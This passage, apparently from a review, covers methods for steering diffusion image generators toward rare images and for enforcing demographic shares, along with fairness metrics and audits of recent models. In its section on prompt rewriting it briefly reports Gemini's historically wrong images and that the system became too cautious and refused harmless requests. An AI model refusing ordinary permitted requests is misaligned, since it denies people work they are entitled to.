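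Computing the gradient through both estimates is slow, so the program treats the second one as fixed. In a test on CelebA, this reduced the time per image from 2.65 to 1.75 seconds and raised the FID only from 32.1 to 34.0. Treating the first estimate as fixed instead of the second removed nearly all the benefit. Applying the guidance only every fifth step saves more time. The guidance weakens toward the end of sampling, when a strong push would interfere with fine detail.

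Um and Ye compared the costs on CelebA, along with the FID against the rarest real faces:

| Method | Preparation | Seconds per image | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | none | 0.43 | 75.4 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 51 hours | 0.71 | about 28 |
| Minority guidance | 2.8 hours | 0.57 | 27.3 |
| Self-guided sampling, every fifth step | none | 0.67 | 19.3 |

Self-guided sampling also had the lowest FID on bedrooms and ImageNet. On the brain scans, it lowered the FID only slightly, from 22.51 to 22.05.

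### Changing the prompt or the starting noise

The same two researchers adapted the idea to text prompts in MinorityPrompt (2025). It appends a special token to the user's prompt and adjusts that token's embedding while the image forms, to produce rarer features. The user's own words don't change, which should keep the image on topic.

Two later comparisons on Stable Diffusion 1.5 disagree about whether the method makes images fit the prompt less well. Park and Um found almost no difference, with its images scoring 31.56 on a standard measure of fit and ordinary ones 31.52. Kim and colleagues, the team that rewarded models for rare images, found a drop from 31.76 to 30.44, and a much larger drop on a measure that predicts which images people prefer. The two teams probably used different settings, since Park and Um report 12 seconds per image and Kim and colleagues report 63, compared with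 about one second for ordinary sampling.

Boost-and-Skip (2025) starts from noise with a larger variance than the usual starting noise and skips the first sampling steps. This adds very little computation and requires no optimised prompt or guidance.

Skipping steps is necessary because a stochastic sampler gradually forgets where it started. Suppose that the noised data have variance 1, as they nearly do when noise is heavy, and that the starting noise has variance 1 + b. By the time the sampler has worked down from the last noise level, T, to level t, the extra variance has shrunk to

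b · α_T / αₜ

In a common noise schedule, α_T is about 0.00004, so only 0.4% of the boost is left when αₜ reaches 0.01. A sampler that starts at αₜ = 0.01 keeps the full boost.

The boost helps because it places more starting points far from the average, where they are more likely to have come from a rare image. In the two-value example, an exact sampler that starts at σ = 4 returns −2 in 5% of cases. If the starting values have twice the correct variance around their mean, the share rises to about 7%, and with four times the variance, to about 10%. Here, −2 is far from the mean of 1.8, but a rare kind of image close to the average could lose share instead.

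Kim and colleagues note that Boost-and-Skip does not work with deterministic samplers, which many current systems use. This is probably because a stochastic sampler's later steps pull images with too much variance back toward realistic ones, while a deterministic sampler preserves more of the distortion.

### Taking the definition of rarity from another network

All these methods define rarity by the model's own training data. Park and Um's JEPA guidance instead uses JEPA-SCORE, the density estimate based on DINOv2. At each guided step, the program estimates the clean image, computes its score and moves the noisy image in the direction that lowers the score.

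The exact score is too slow to compute repeatedly because it requires every singular value of a very large matrix, so Park and Um use only the largest three or nine. On 1,000 CelebA faces, the largest nine accounted for 79% of the variance between images, and the other values were nearly the same for every face. Park and Um leave the first fifth of sampling unguided because the early estimates are too blurry for DINOv2. DINOv2 also never receives the prompt, so the image needs time to take on the requested content before guidance starts.

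They then compared the methods by FID against the 10,000 real images with the lowest JEPA-SCORE, which are the rarest by this definition.

| Method | CelebA | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 12.1 | 26.4 |
| Sehwag and colleagues | 61.6 | 42.3 |
| Minority guidance | 58.3 | 34.8 |
| Self-guided sampling | 61.8 | 37.9 |
| Boost-and-Skip | 67.1 | 32.0 |
| JEPA guidance | 8.5 | 18.3 |

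Every earlier method did worse than no steering. On CelebA, the methods that had come closest to the rarest faces as defined by neighbour distance ended up far from the rarest faces as defined by JEPA-SCORE. The two definitions evidently pick out different faces, so a claim that a method produces minority samples is hard to interpret without knowing which definition of rarity it uses. JEPA guidance also has an advantage in this test, since it optimises the same score used to select the reference images. The earlier methods had less of an advantage in their own tests, which selected reference images by neighbour distance, a measure none of those methods optimised directly.

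As a more independent check, Park and Um showed 31 people pairs of images generated from the same prompts. Participants judged the JEPA-guided image more atypical in 81% of comparisons with ordinary sampling, and preferred it for quality and fit to the prompt in 47%. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, JEPA guidance took 10.4 seconds per image, compared with 1.5 for ordinary sampling and 7.2 for self-guided sampling.

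### Fine-tuning the model

Kim and colleagues move the extra computation from sampling to training. Their minority preference optimisation rewards the model for images with a high minority score and stores the learned changes in a small add-on that users can attach, detach or scale. Training needs a list of captions but no real images. With the add-on attached, Stable Diffusion 1.5 still takes about one second per image, and the average minority score rises from 0.213 to 0.229, close to MinorityPrompt's 0.231.

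The images lose some quality by two of the paper's measures. The score for fit to the prompt falls from 31.8 to 30.8, and one predictor of human preference falls from 5.8 to 4.4, though another rises slightly. Kim and colleagues nevertheless say that the method improves perceptual quality over ordinary sampling.

Kim and colleagues mainly want to use the model to recognise images. To classify a picture with a diffusion model, a program adds noise to it, has the network predict that noise under each possible label, and picks the label with the smallest error. They split CIFAR-10 pictures into rare and common groups by neighbour distance, a different measure from the one they had rewarded. Accuracy rose from 73% to about 81% on the rare group and from 79% to about 82.5% on the common group. This is good evidence that the tuning improved more than the measure it rewarded.

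The benefit does not extend to every dataset or model. With Stable Diffusion 2.0, accuracy rose from 51.5% to 55.3% on a small version of ImageNet but fell from 88.6% to 87.0% on CIFAR-10. With version 1.5, accuracy fell from 62.9% to 55.3% on LabelMe and from 81.8% to 76.8% on VOC2007, two collections of everyday scenes. Kim and colleagues blame pictures with several objects and inconsistent labels. Those problems may make the datasets hard, but they don't fully explain why the tuned model did worse than the original.

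### Producing more rare images than the data contain

The FID results for these methods do not show that ordinary sampling under-produces rare images. Um and colleagues' ordinary CelebA sampler had an FID of 75.05 against the 10,000 rarest faces but 2.93 against the whole dataset. Those 10,000 faces are about 5% of CelebA, so a perfect copy of the dataset would also have a high FID against them. A method can get a low FID against them only by making rare faces much more common than they are in the data.

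In one experiment relevant to restoring the true proportions, Um and colleagues set w to 1 and drew all the CelebA levels equally often. If the ordinary model produced too few images from the rarest levels, this would return each level to its correct share. The FID against the whole dataset was 2.91, almost the same as the 2.93 for ordinary sampling. Either the ordinary model's proportions were already close to correct, or FID is too coarse to detect the difference. The experiment also suggests a more useful way to run minority guidance, in which a developer chooses how often to draw each level instead of always requesting the rarest.

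Over-producing rare images is reasonable when someone needs many examples of a rare condition, but it is a poor default for a public image generator, because a user who asks for an image of a nurse has not asked for an especially atypical one.

None of these methods targets a social group, so any change in a group's share is a side effect. Steering toward low density can even reduce a small group's share if its images are closely packed, like the passport photographs in the earlier example. Using JEPA guidance, Park and Um produced sample pictures of elderly women in military dress, African-American baseball players and men with long hair, which they describe as atypical. These few pictures suggest that the method can depict groups that ordinary sampling leaves out, but they don't show how often it does so or for which groups.

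Um and Ye show that a developer can combine self-guided sampling with a classifier for "male" or "female" to request rare faces of either gender. This again requires a trained classifier and a list of groups, which the newer methods were designed to avoid.

### Training classifiers on the added images

Rare images may be more useful as training data than as finished pictures. Um and Ye trained a network to recognise the 40 CelebA attributes, using either the real training images alone or those images plus 50,000 generated faces. An existing classifier labelled the generated faces. Park and Um extended the comparison to Boost-and-Skip and to 30,000 faces from JEPA guidance. Precision is the fraction of the network's positive predictions that are correct, recall is the fraction of true cases it finds, and F1 combines the two.

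| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real images only | 0.815 | 0.710 | 0.746 |
| With ordinary samples | 0.808 | 0.711 | 0.742 |
| With self-guided samples | 0.822 | 0.724 | 0.757 |
| With Boost-and-Skip samples | 0.819 | 0.723 | 0.755 |
| With JEPA-guided samples | 0.824 | 0.731 | 0.775 |

Adding ordinary samples labelled by the same classifier did not help, so the gains seem to come from the kind of image added and not just from extra data or knowledge in the labels. The gains are small, at one or two percentage points of recall, and each figure is an average of three runs.

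The F1 of 0.775 for JEPA guidance probably overstates its lead. It equals the harmonic mean of the precision and recall in its row. The other four F1 scores are each about 0.013 below the harmonic mean for their own row, as happens when F1 is calculated for each attribute and then averaged. If all five scores were harmonic means, JEPA guidance would score 0.775 and self-guided sampling 0.770.

For fairness, the added images need to help the network with the people it served worst. An average over 40 attributes doesn't show whether they do, because it may rise through better recognition of smiles or lipstick while recognition of bald people, or of any attribute in darker-skinned faces, stays the same. The labels may also be unreliable. If the existing classifier makes more mistakes on unusual faces, using it to label thousands of them adds those mistakes to the training data.

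### Suppressing rare features with the same controls

Methods that steer a model toward rare images can also steer it away from them. Um and colleagues warn that someone could do this maliciously by choosing a low level in minority guidance, and Um and Ye warn of the same misuse with a negative guidance strength. Park and Um add that reversing JEPA guidance could amplify "demographic or stylistic homogeneity".

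Minority guidance can also steer a model toward common images. When Um and colleagues chose the most common level and raised w, the images concentrated in dense regions of the data, and the faces increasingly looked straight at the camera. Under the formula for self-guided sampling, reversing the sign of w would reduce the feature in the earlier example from 5% of images to about 0.5%, instead of raising it to 34%.

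A developer could also suppress rare features unintentionally. Common images tend to have fewer visible defects, so steering toward high density to get more reliable pictures might also remove rare features. The images could look better than before, and users who saw only a few at a time would be unlikely to notice what was missing.

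## Choosing a fair share for each group and enforcing it

Methods that steer a model toward rare images change a social group's share only as a side effect. To control the share directly, a developer needs a list of groups, a target for each group and a way to count who appears in the output. The targets don't follow from the mathematics of diffusion, so the developer has to choose them. Kim and colleagues' StayFair, for example, allows either the training data's shares or equal shares.

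### Five possible targets

Matching the training data requires the least judgment from a developer, who doesn't have to decide how society should look. Any remaining gap between the outputs and the data comes from the model. But nobody chose the proportions in the data, which depend on who owned cameras, what photographers published, how people wrote captions and which images a filter removed.

A population target gives every person the same chance of being depicted, which suits a prompt like "a person", but it is hard to choose which population to match. About six in ten people live in Asia, so pictures that matched the world population would look odd to many users in Finland or Nigeria. A local target would avoid this, but the same prompt would then produce different people in different countries, and users in a homogeneous country would rarely see anyone from elsewhere.

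When a prompt names an occupation, the developer can match each group's share of the pictures to its share of the workforce, so that the pictures give an accurate impression of who does the job. However, past exclusion helped to shape that workforce, and pictures that copy it may strengthen the expectation that only certain people belong there. Reliable statistics also exist only for some jobs, countries and groups.

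Equal shares treat no group as the default and are easy to check, but they depend heavily on how the groups are defined. *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* (Shen, Du and colleagues, 2023) used four racial classes, and put White, Middle Eastern and Latino faces into one of them because classifiers struggled to tell some categories apart. With equal shares, those three groups together get a quarter of the pictures, but they would get half if each had its own class.

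The last option is to let users decide. A hospital trying to recruit men as nurses wants different pictures than a historian does, and Shen and colleagues favour this kind of control because ideas of fairness vary with the context. But most people type a short prompt and specify nothing, so the developer still has to choose a default. Users could also choose to exclude a group altogether.

### A nurse, a CEO and a soldier in 1943

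Nearly 90% of registered nurses in the United States are women, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the workforce target for "a nurse" is nearly 90% women. Equal shares and a population target both give about 50%. People who disagree about which target is right can still agree that a model's output is unfair. Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew only women for "nurse" with all four prompt templates that Seshadri and colleagues tried, which is too few men under any of the three targets.

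It is unclear even who counts as "a CEO". Women hold roughly three in ten chief executive jobs in US labour statistics, which include small organisations, but about one in ten at the 500 largest companies. A user who types "a CEO" may picture the head of a large company, and the training data probably contain more photographs of such people.

The prompt "a soldier in 1943" doesn't specify an army. The Soviet Union, China, the United States and Germany had some of the largest forces, and the British Indian Army had about two million men. If the images matched the people who served, most would show men, of many ethnicities, and a few would show women, mostly Soviet. Equal shares would make half of the soldiers women. The training data probably over-represent American, British and German soldiers, because many captions are in English and many photographs of those armies are online.

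Adding one word to a prompt can change the correct share for each group. Almost all German soldiers in 1943 were white men, apart from a few small units such as one recruited from Indian prisoners of war. An "American soldier" could be Black or white, but the army was segregated, so a picture of a mixed infantry squad would usually be wrong even if each group had the correct share across all the pictures.

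These cases are a reason to choose the target for each prompt, not once for the whole model. A user who names a real time and place is asking for people who could have been there, so historical accuracy should come first. A user who asks for "a nurse" or "a CEO" usually wants an illustrative image, so a developer could reasonably match each group's share of the workforce, show groups equally or choose something in between, as long as users can find out which target applies and override it.

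### Fairness discrepancy

Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, introduced the measure that many later papers use. Fairness discrepancy (FD) is the Euclidean distance between the generated shares g and the target shares t:

FD = √( (g₁ − t₁)² + (g₂ − t₂)² + … )

If a model produces 90% women and 10% men, and the target is equal shares, then

FD = √( (0.9 − 0.5)² + (0.1 − 0.5)² ) = 0.566

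With two groups, FD is √2 times the gap between either group's share and its target. If the target is equal shares, an FD of 0.1 therefore means a split of about 57 to 43.

An FD value is hard to interpret without knowing the target shares. If women make up 10% of the CEOs a model generates, FD is 0.566 when the target is equal shares, 0.283 when it is a workforce with 30% women, and zero when it is a workforce with 10%. FD also depends on the number of groups. When every image shows the same group, FD against equal shares is 0.707 for two groups, 0.816 for three and 0.866 for four.

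Pooling several prompts can hide a severe imbalance. If every doctor is a man and every nurse is a woman, and the model draws equal numbers of each, the pooled FD is zero, but the FD for each prompt is 0.707. Prompts that mean the same thing can also give very different results. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) found that about 55% of the faces Stable Diffusion generated were women for the prompt "a photo with the face of a person", but only 23% were for "a photo with the face of one person".

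### How classifier errors distort the result

An auditor usually relies on a classifier to count the groups in thousands of images. Suppose the classifier correctly labels a fraction a of the women and a fraction b of the men. If the true share of women is p, the expected measured share is

a·p + (1 − b)·(1 − p)

The first term counts women labelled correctly, and the second counts men labelled as women.

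Teo and colleagues tested how much this matters by having people label about 9,000 images from each of two generative adversarial networks and about 2,000 from Stable Diffusion. In one set, 64.2% of the faces were women. A classifier that was right for 94.7% of women and 98.3% of men measured 61.0%. This 3.2-point error is enough to lower the FD against equal shares from 0.201 to 0.156, so the model seems more than a fifth less biased than it is. A weaker classifier, right for 80.1% of women and 91.9% of men, measured 53.2%, which lowers the FD to 0.045 and makes the model look almost balanced. For a perfectly balanced model, the weaker classifier would measure 44% women.

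They correct the measured share by solving the equation for p:

p = (measured share − (1 − b)) / (a + b − 1)

This gives 63.8% with the better classifier and 63.6% with the weaker one, both close to the true 64.2%. They also point out that two earlier papers claimed fairness gains of under 1%, far smaller than the measurement errors they found under the same setup.

The correction needs accurate values of a and b. Teo and colleagues measured them on real faces and found that they carried over well to generated ones. They may not carry over once a developer trains a model to satisfy a classifier, because the model can learn to produce faces that the classifier mislabels.

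Another problem is that many papers average the classifier's probabilities instead of counting its labels. A model that draws 50 clearly male and 50 clearly female faces gets the same 50% average as a model that draws 100 ambiguous faces, each rated 50% likely to be a woman.

### What equal shares can hide

FD measures only how often each group appears in a model's output, not how well the model generates that group. If a model produces 50 different women and the same man 50 times, its FD for gender is zero. Teo and colleagues note that some researchers instead define fairness as equal quality for every group, a standard this model would fail.

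Adding an overall quality score doesn't always reveal the problem. *Balancing Act* (Parihar, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) compared several ways to balance gender in a face model. A method that edits the network's internal features scored best on both FD (0.001) and Fréchet Inception distance (37.4), but its images had visible artefacts and distorted faces. As with restored faces, a group can have the right share of the output and still fare worse than others. A developer should therefore measure quality and variety separately within each group, and look at the images too.

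### Changing what the model learns

Some methods change the model itself so that it produces the target shares without further steering. Choi and colleagues set the target with a second, smaller collection of images whose proportions the developer trusts. A classifier learns to tell the two collections apart, and its output shows how much more common each kind of image is in the trusted one. Training then gives each image from the large collection the weight

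p(image in trusted collection) / p(image in large collection)

If men make up 10% of the large collection and 50% of the trusted one, each picture of a man ideally gets a weight of 5 and each picture of a woman a weight of 0.56. The method requires no group labels during training, but someone still has to decide which collection to trust. Choi and colleagues tested it on generative adversarial networks, not diffusion models. When the large collection had a 90 to 10 imbalance, the weights reduced bias by about 49% on average compared with training on both collections without weights.

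Shen and colleagues instead fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, an already trained model. Their program generates a batch of images, and a classifier estimates which group each face belongs to. The program then draws a set of groups from the target distribution and assigns them to the images in whichever way requires the least total change. It repeats this for many draws to measure the confidence of each assignment. Training pushes an image toward its assigned group only if the confidence is high enough. Other loss terms keep each image close to what the original model would have made from the same starting noise and keep the faces realistic.

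Training through the whole sampling process is difficult because the gradient becomes enormous and erratic as it passes back through many denoising steps. In one trial, the loss had not fallen after 1,000 rounds. Shen and colleagues solved this by dropping the terms in the gradient that link one step to another.

They trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. When they balanced gender and race together, the average gap between the shares of men and women fell from 67 to 16 percentage points, or from a split of about 84/16 to about 58/42. The average gap between racial groups fell from 42 to 9 points.

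Balancing one attribute can unbalance another. When Shen and colleagues tuned the model for race alone, the gender gap grew from 67 to 74 points. Tuning for both gender and race lowered the share of older people, defined as roughly 40 and over, from 20.2% to 14.7%. They then added a target of 25% older people, and the model reached 24.8% on average. They applied the age target within each combination of gender and race, since a model could otherwise meet it by generating young white women and old Black men.

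The choice of what to fine-tune also matters. Fine-tuning the image network lowered the gender gap about as much as fine-tuning the text encoder, and it kept the pictures closer to the originals. But it sometimes damaged skin texture, and the model got better at producing faces that the classifier assigned to one gender but people would assign to the other. Shen and colleagues recommend fine-tuning the text encoder or the prompt instead. Models tuned this way still drift from their target when users change the guidance scale.

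### Steering a batch together

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and enforce the shares during sampling. One way is to assign half of the images to each gender in advance and guide each one with a classifier, but Parihar and colleagues found that this distorts many faces. Some facial features have already formed by the time the classifier can reliably classify a noisy image. The researchers sorted female faces by their distance from a gender classifier's dividing line and pushed them all toward male. Faces near the line changed cleanly, while those far from it were distorted.

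Their alternative is to generate the whole batch together. A small predictor reads features from the middle of the diffusion network and estimates each group's share of the batch. The sampler then adjusts those features to bring the estimate closer to the target. Because no particular image has to change, most changes occur in images near the boundary between groups.

On a celebrity face model, this reduced FD from 0.178 to 0.049 for gender and from 0.334 to 0.113 for race, with slightly better image quality. Training the predictor took about 2,000 images labelled by an existing classifier. Larger batches lowered FD, which for gender was 0.108 with two images at a time and 0.046 with 100. The method matched skewed targets less closely, with an FD of 0.168 when the target was 80% men and 0.325 when it was 90% Black faces.

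Parihar and colleagues also claim success with three age groups and four racial groups, but their table for this repeats numbers from a different experiment. Later tests on Stable Diffusion suggest that the method works poorly with several racial groups.

They then used the method to generate 9,000 Black faces, which they added to a race classifier's training set of 10,000 white faces and 1,000 Black ones. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% for Black women and from 70% to 91% for Black men, while it fell by about two points for white people. The worst-served people clearly benefited here, whereas the average gains from adding rare images in earlier work left that uncertain. Part of the gain may come from balancing the numbers, which a developer could also do by giving the real Black faces more weight.

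### Describing the groups in words

Most of these methods need labelled images or a classifier for every attribute. *Debias Anything* (d'Audiffret, Vladimirova and Franceschi, 2026) uses short text descriptions instead. It relies on an encoder similar to CLIP, which places the text "a photo of an old person" near pictures of old people. The direction from "a photo of a person" to "a photo of an old person" represents old age, and an image's position along that direction gives its score for old age.

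The encoder works on finished images, but the sampler has only noisy ones. The posterior mean is a poor substitute because it is a blurry average. d'Audiffret and colleagues therefore train an adapter, a small network that reads the diffusion model's internal features and predicts where the finished image will lie in the encoder's space. They train it once for each image generator, without labels for any attribute. At each guided sampling step, the program

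1. scores every image in the batch for every group;
2. assigns the images to groups so that the target shares are met exactly and the total score is as high as possible;
3. pushes each image toward its assigned group.

They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four occupations (doctor, firefighter, nurse and receptionist) and equal shares as the target. The FD figures below are averages over the occupations. DiffLens, another method, uses labelled images to find and edit the internal features that represent an attribute.

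| Method | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Shen and colleagues | 0.050 | 0.746 | 0.198 |
| Parihar and colleagues | 0.222 | 0.506 | 0.544 |
| DiffLens | 0.046 | 0.049 | 0.401 |
| d'Audiffret and colleagues | 0.200 | 0.206 | 0.195 |

d'Audiffret and colleagues reduced FD to about 0.20 for all three attributes, and image quality improved slightly. Other methods did much better on some attributes but not on all three. The model from Shen and colleagues probably did badly on age because its developers had tuned it only for gender and race.

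The age results also show that equal shares can be an odd target. The test used three age groups (0 to 19, 20 to 59, and 60 and over), so a perfect score would require a third of the doctors and firefighters to look younger than 20. A lower FD here means less believable pictures, so the low scores for age are no reason to prefer a method.

The gender average combines very different results for different occupations. Doctors and firefighters ended within about 7 percentage points of an even split, but nurses were still 71% women and receptionists 77%. d'Audiffret and colleagues explain that guidance can only favour images the model already tends to produce, and Stable Diffusion almost never draws a male nurse. If one in every 1,000 of its nurse pictures showed a man, guidance would have to multiply the odds of a male nurse by about 400 to reach 29% men and by 999 to reach an even split. Methods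 that edit the network can go further because they change what it computes.

### Restoring variety after balancing

Fairness guidance can make the members of a group look more alike. In one example from d'Audiffret and colleagues, six celebrity-style faces were all women before guidance, and some had their heads turned or were looking away. Guidance turned three of them into men, but it also made all six look straight ahead from the centre of the picture.

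To counter this, the researchers added the rarity term from self-guided sampling, but compared the two estimates of the image in the encoder's space. With this term, one of the men turned his head and gained a moustache, and one of the women looked older.

The measured improvement is smaller than the pictures suggest. On CelebA, the Vendi score for variety rose from 6.26 to 6.43 when balancing gender and from 6.62 to 6.91 when balancing eyeglasses. The rarity term also lowered FD for gender from 0.031 to 0.006, but image quality got slightly worse for eyeglasses. These scores cover all the images together, so they don't show whether variety returned within each group.

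Steering eyeglasses also changed the balance of men and women. At the strongest setting, the split on CelebA went from about 57/43 to about 74/26. A developer would need to set targets for combinations of attributes to prevent this. The experiments cover only faces and equal shares, and most of the main results come from a single run.

The method also enforces shares only across a batch, so it can't help someone who asks for a single picture. d'Audiffret and colleagues add that the same control can set a group's share to zero, and that their method doesn't determine which distribution is fair.

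### Rewriting the prompt

A service that makes one image at a time can pick a group at random for each request and add it to the prompt. If it adds "male" to half of the requests for a nurse and "female" to the other half, the shares should be nearly even over many users. This requires no retraining and works with any generator that follows instructions, whether or not it uses diffusion.

Fair Diffusion, an early method, adds such words when it finds a known occupation in the prompt. In tests by Parihar and colleagues, it lowered the FD from 0.355 to 0.035 for doctors, but only from 0.317 to 0.227 for general pictures of people. In July 2022, OpenAI announced a change to how DALL·E 2 handled prompts that described a person without giving a race or gender. Users soon found signs that the system was adding hidden words to prompts.

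A well-known failure of an automatic diversity measure came in February 2024, when Google's Gemini responded to requests for German soldiers from 1943 with pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Other historical prompts gave similar results, and Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, wrote in a blog post that the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to account for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. He added that Gemini had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. He did not say whether the tuning involved hidden changes to the prompt.

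Raghavan wrote that users who ask for a specific kind of person, or for people in a particular historical setting, should get what they asked for, which amounts to choosing the target according to the prompt. Google mistakenly applied a default meant for open-ended prompts to one that already specified who should appear.

Wan, Wu and colleagues measured the same problem in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), using 756 fact-checked test cases. When they instructed DALL-E 3 to show diverse people, its pictures included more groups but became less historically accurate. Their remedy is to have a language model recall or look up who was actually involved, then add those facts to the prompt, so it depends on the language model getting the history right.

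Rewriting prompts can also introduce stereotypes. Many commercial systems use a language model to expand every prompt before the image generator receives it. Users usually can't turn this off, and web interfaces don't show them the new text. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, examined the rewritten prompts from DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5. They wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", then translated them and added a place, which gave 8,960 prompts in 15 languages.

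They first measured how much the meaning of each rewritten prompt changed when the user named a place. It changed least for the United States, by 0.21 to 0.31 on a scale where 0 means no change, and most for Finland, by up to 0.47. Some of this gap may come from translation, since the prompts without a place were in English. They then looked for words that the rewriters added unusually often for one place. For Swiss and Nordic settings, at least one of the ten most distinctive words appeared in 77% to 96% of the prompts, whatever the topic. The rewriters added snow and pine trees to prompts for Finland, pyramids for Egypt and sombreros for Mexico.

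To test whether these words affect the pictures, Urman and colleagues gave the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten versions to two image models that do no rewriting. Kangaroos became distinctive of Australia, and pubs distinctive of Britain, only in pictures made from the rewritten prompts. Because each model made both sets of pictures, this is strong evidence that the rewriting caused the difference. The main test covered only the United States, Britain, Australia and India, but a smaller test on Switzerland gave results in the same direction.

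The audit's results also matter for group shares, although it did not count people by gender or race. A rewriter could give Finnish people their target share of the output and still show nearly all of them in snow. Developers can fix part of this by changing the rewriter and leaving the image model as it is.

However, removing the rewriter would not be enough, because in the test on India the image models produced bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts. The language of a prompt can have a similar effect. *SoS* (2026) found trees in more than 68% of the images that one model generated from Finnish prompts.

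## Who is harmed, and when it is discrimination

Skewed images can harm people by shaping how others see their group, by giving them a worse product, or by influencing a decision about them. Each group's share of a generator's output isn't enough to establish whether anyone is worse off. In 2017, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues distinguished representational harm, which comes from how a system depicts a group, from allocative harm, which is losing something like a job, a diagnosis or a benefit. Most studies of image generators document representational harm, while discrimination law deals mostly with allocative harm.

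### How a skewed output reaches a person

A group's absence is hard to notice because no single picture is wrong. Gillespie (2024, *Generative AI and the politics of visibility*) repeatedly gave three widely available AI tools prompts designed to reveal what they present as normal. The tools rarely depicted less common identities and ways of life. The harm comes from repetition, because viewers who keep seeing the same kind of person in a role may come to treat anyone else in it as out of place. People from the missing group may also decide the role is not for them.

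A model can also stereotype a group by showing it too often. *Generative Discrimination* (Hacker, Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues, 2024) cites a Washington Post test in which Stable Diffusion XL drew only non-white people when asked for a person receiving social services, although 63% of food stamp recipients in US survey data were white.

A group can be harmed even at exactly its target share if the model draws its members all alike, and fairness discrepancy would not detect this. AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024), in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, found that Stable Diffusion drew nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards, brown skin and traditional clothes.

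Worse service harms the person using the generator. If people who look like a user make up 5% of the pictures for "a lawyer", that user needs to generate 20 pictures on average to get one that resembles them, while a user whose group makes up the other 95% needs about 1.05. The first user can name their group in the prompt, but the result may still be worse.

In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) asked 27 generators for people in eight occupations. The prompts named a race, ethnicity or nationality but never mentioned looks. They scored the faces with two main automated measures of attractiveness. For every generator, faces requested as "White" scored higher on average on both measures than those requested as "Black" or "Nigerian".

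Such measures may be biased towards white faces, so Alvero and colleagues also scored photographs of real people. The gap between white and Black people was 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations in the photographs, but 0.61 and 0.74 in the generated faces. A constant bias in the measures therefore can't explain the whole gap in the generated faces. The measures agree only moderately with human ratings, though, and a user may want more from a portrait than attractiveness.

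Allocative harm takes more steps. A recruiter might see many pictures of male engineers, find it harder to imagine a woman in the job, and reject a qualified woman. Or a company might train a skin cancer detector on generated images with too few examples of dark skin, so that the detector misses a tumour and a patient gets treatment too late. Any of these steps might not happen, so a skewed output is not by itself evidence that anyone was denied a job or a timely diagnosis.

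### Audits of recent generators

Most audits ask about occupations, but *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* also covers everyday activities, objects and places. It used 3,217 prompts without gender words, such as "a person who is" followed by an activity, and generated 200 images per prompt with each of five FLUX and Stable Diffusion models. The program that labelled gender agreed with human labels on 228 of 229 test photographs. Averaged over the five models, women's shares for some groups of activities were:

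| Activity | Share of women |
|---|---|
| Baby care | 88% |
| Shopping | 83% |
| Laundry | 68% |
| Job interviews | 41% |
| Regular work | 34% |
| Money | 24% |
| Computer gaming | 9% |
| Car maintenance | 8% |

The paper suggests that the models may exaggerate real differences in these activities, as they do for many occupations, but it lacks the matching statistics to test this. Women do more baby care than men in most countries, so 88% may or may not be an exaggeration. The figure for regular work is clearly low compared with the US workforce, which is nearly half women. Larger models were not noticeably less biased than smaller ones.

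*Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compared four generations of Stable Diffusion, from version 1.5 to version 3 Medium, on 20 occupations with 100 images each. Women's share of the images averaged 20 to 46 percentage points below their share of the US workforce. Women are 48% of US scientists, but 82% to 99% of the scientists the models drew were men. A small comparison on five occupations suggested that OpenAI's GPT-image-1 was slightly less biased.

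The same paper reports that 57.6% of the images for traditionally female occupations showed men. This is hard to reconcile with the larger audit, in which 96% of the images for nursing jobs showed women. The choice of occupations may explain part of the difference. Another possible cause is DeepFace, the automatic classifier that assigned the gender labels. If it often mislabels generated women as men, the images showed more women than the paper reports.

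*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* tested Imagen 4 Fast, FLUX Schnell and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo with 150 prompts that each named an occupation, a place or a surname. Imagen over-produced white people more than the other two models did, and its skin tones were lighter and more uniform. Which model represents people worst depends on the measure, because Stable Diffusion's racial shares were the furthest from census figures overall, yet it produced the widest range of skin tones.

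Not every system favours men. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (Hammad and Sowah, 2025) found a bias toward women in one of the systems tested.

*Stable Bias* (Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, 2023), the best-known early audit, tested DALL·E 2 and two versions of Stable Diffusion with prompts for 146 occupations. The researchers grouped similar images and checked which groups the pictures for each occupation fell into, rather than assigning each face a race and gender. All three systems under-represented marginalised identities, and DALL·E 2 had the least variety. Those systems are several generations old, so the audit is better evidence of where the problem began than of how today's products behave.

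Audits measure a model's default output, which may differ from what people notice or mind. Klassert and colleagues collected users' judgments of bias in pictures from five models and found that the standard bias measures only partly agreed with those judgments.

### What the images do to viewers

AlDahoul and colleagues tested whether AI-generated faces affect viewers' biases in a preregistered survey experiment. People who saw inclusive faces expressed less racial and gender bias, and those who saw non-inclusive faces expressed more. Labelling the faces as AI-generated made no difference, so labels may not protect viewers from the influence of such images. The experiment did not measure how participants treated anyone.

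An older experiment with image search gives an idea of the size of such effects. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015), in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, showed people search results with altered shares of men and women, then asked them to estimate the real shares. The pictures accounted for about 7% of the later estimate, and people's earlier opinions for most of the rest. Someone who thought that half of all lawyers were women, and then saw pictures in which 10% were, would lower the estimate to about

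0.93 × 50% + 0.07 × 10% = 47%

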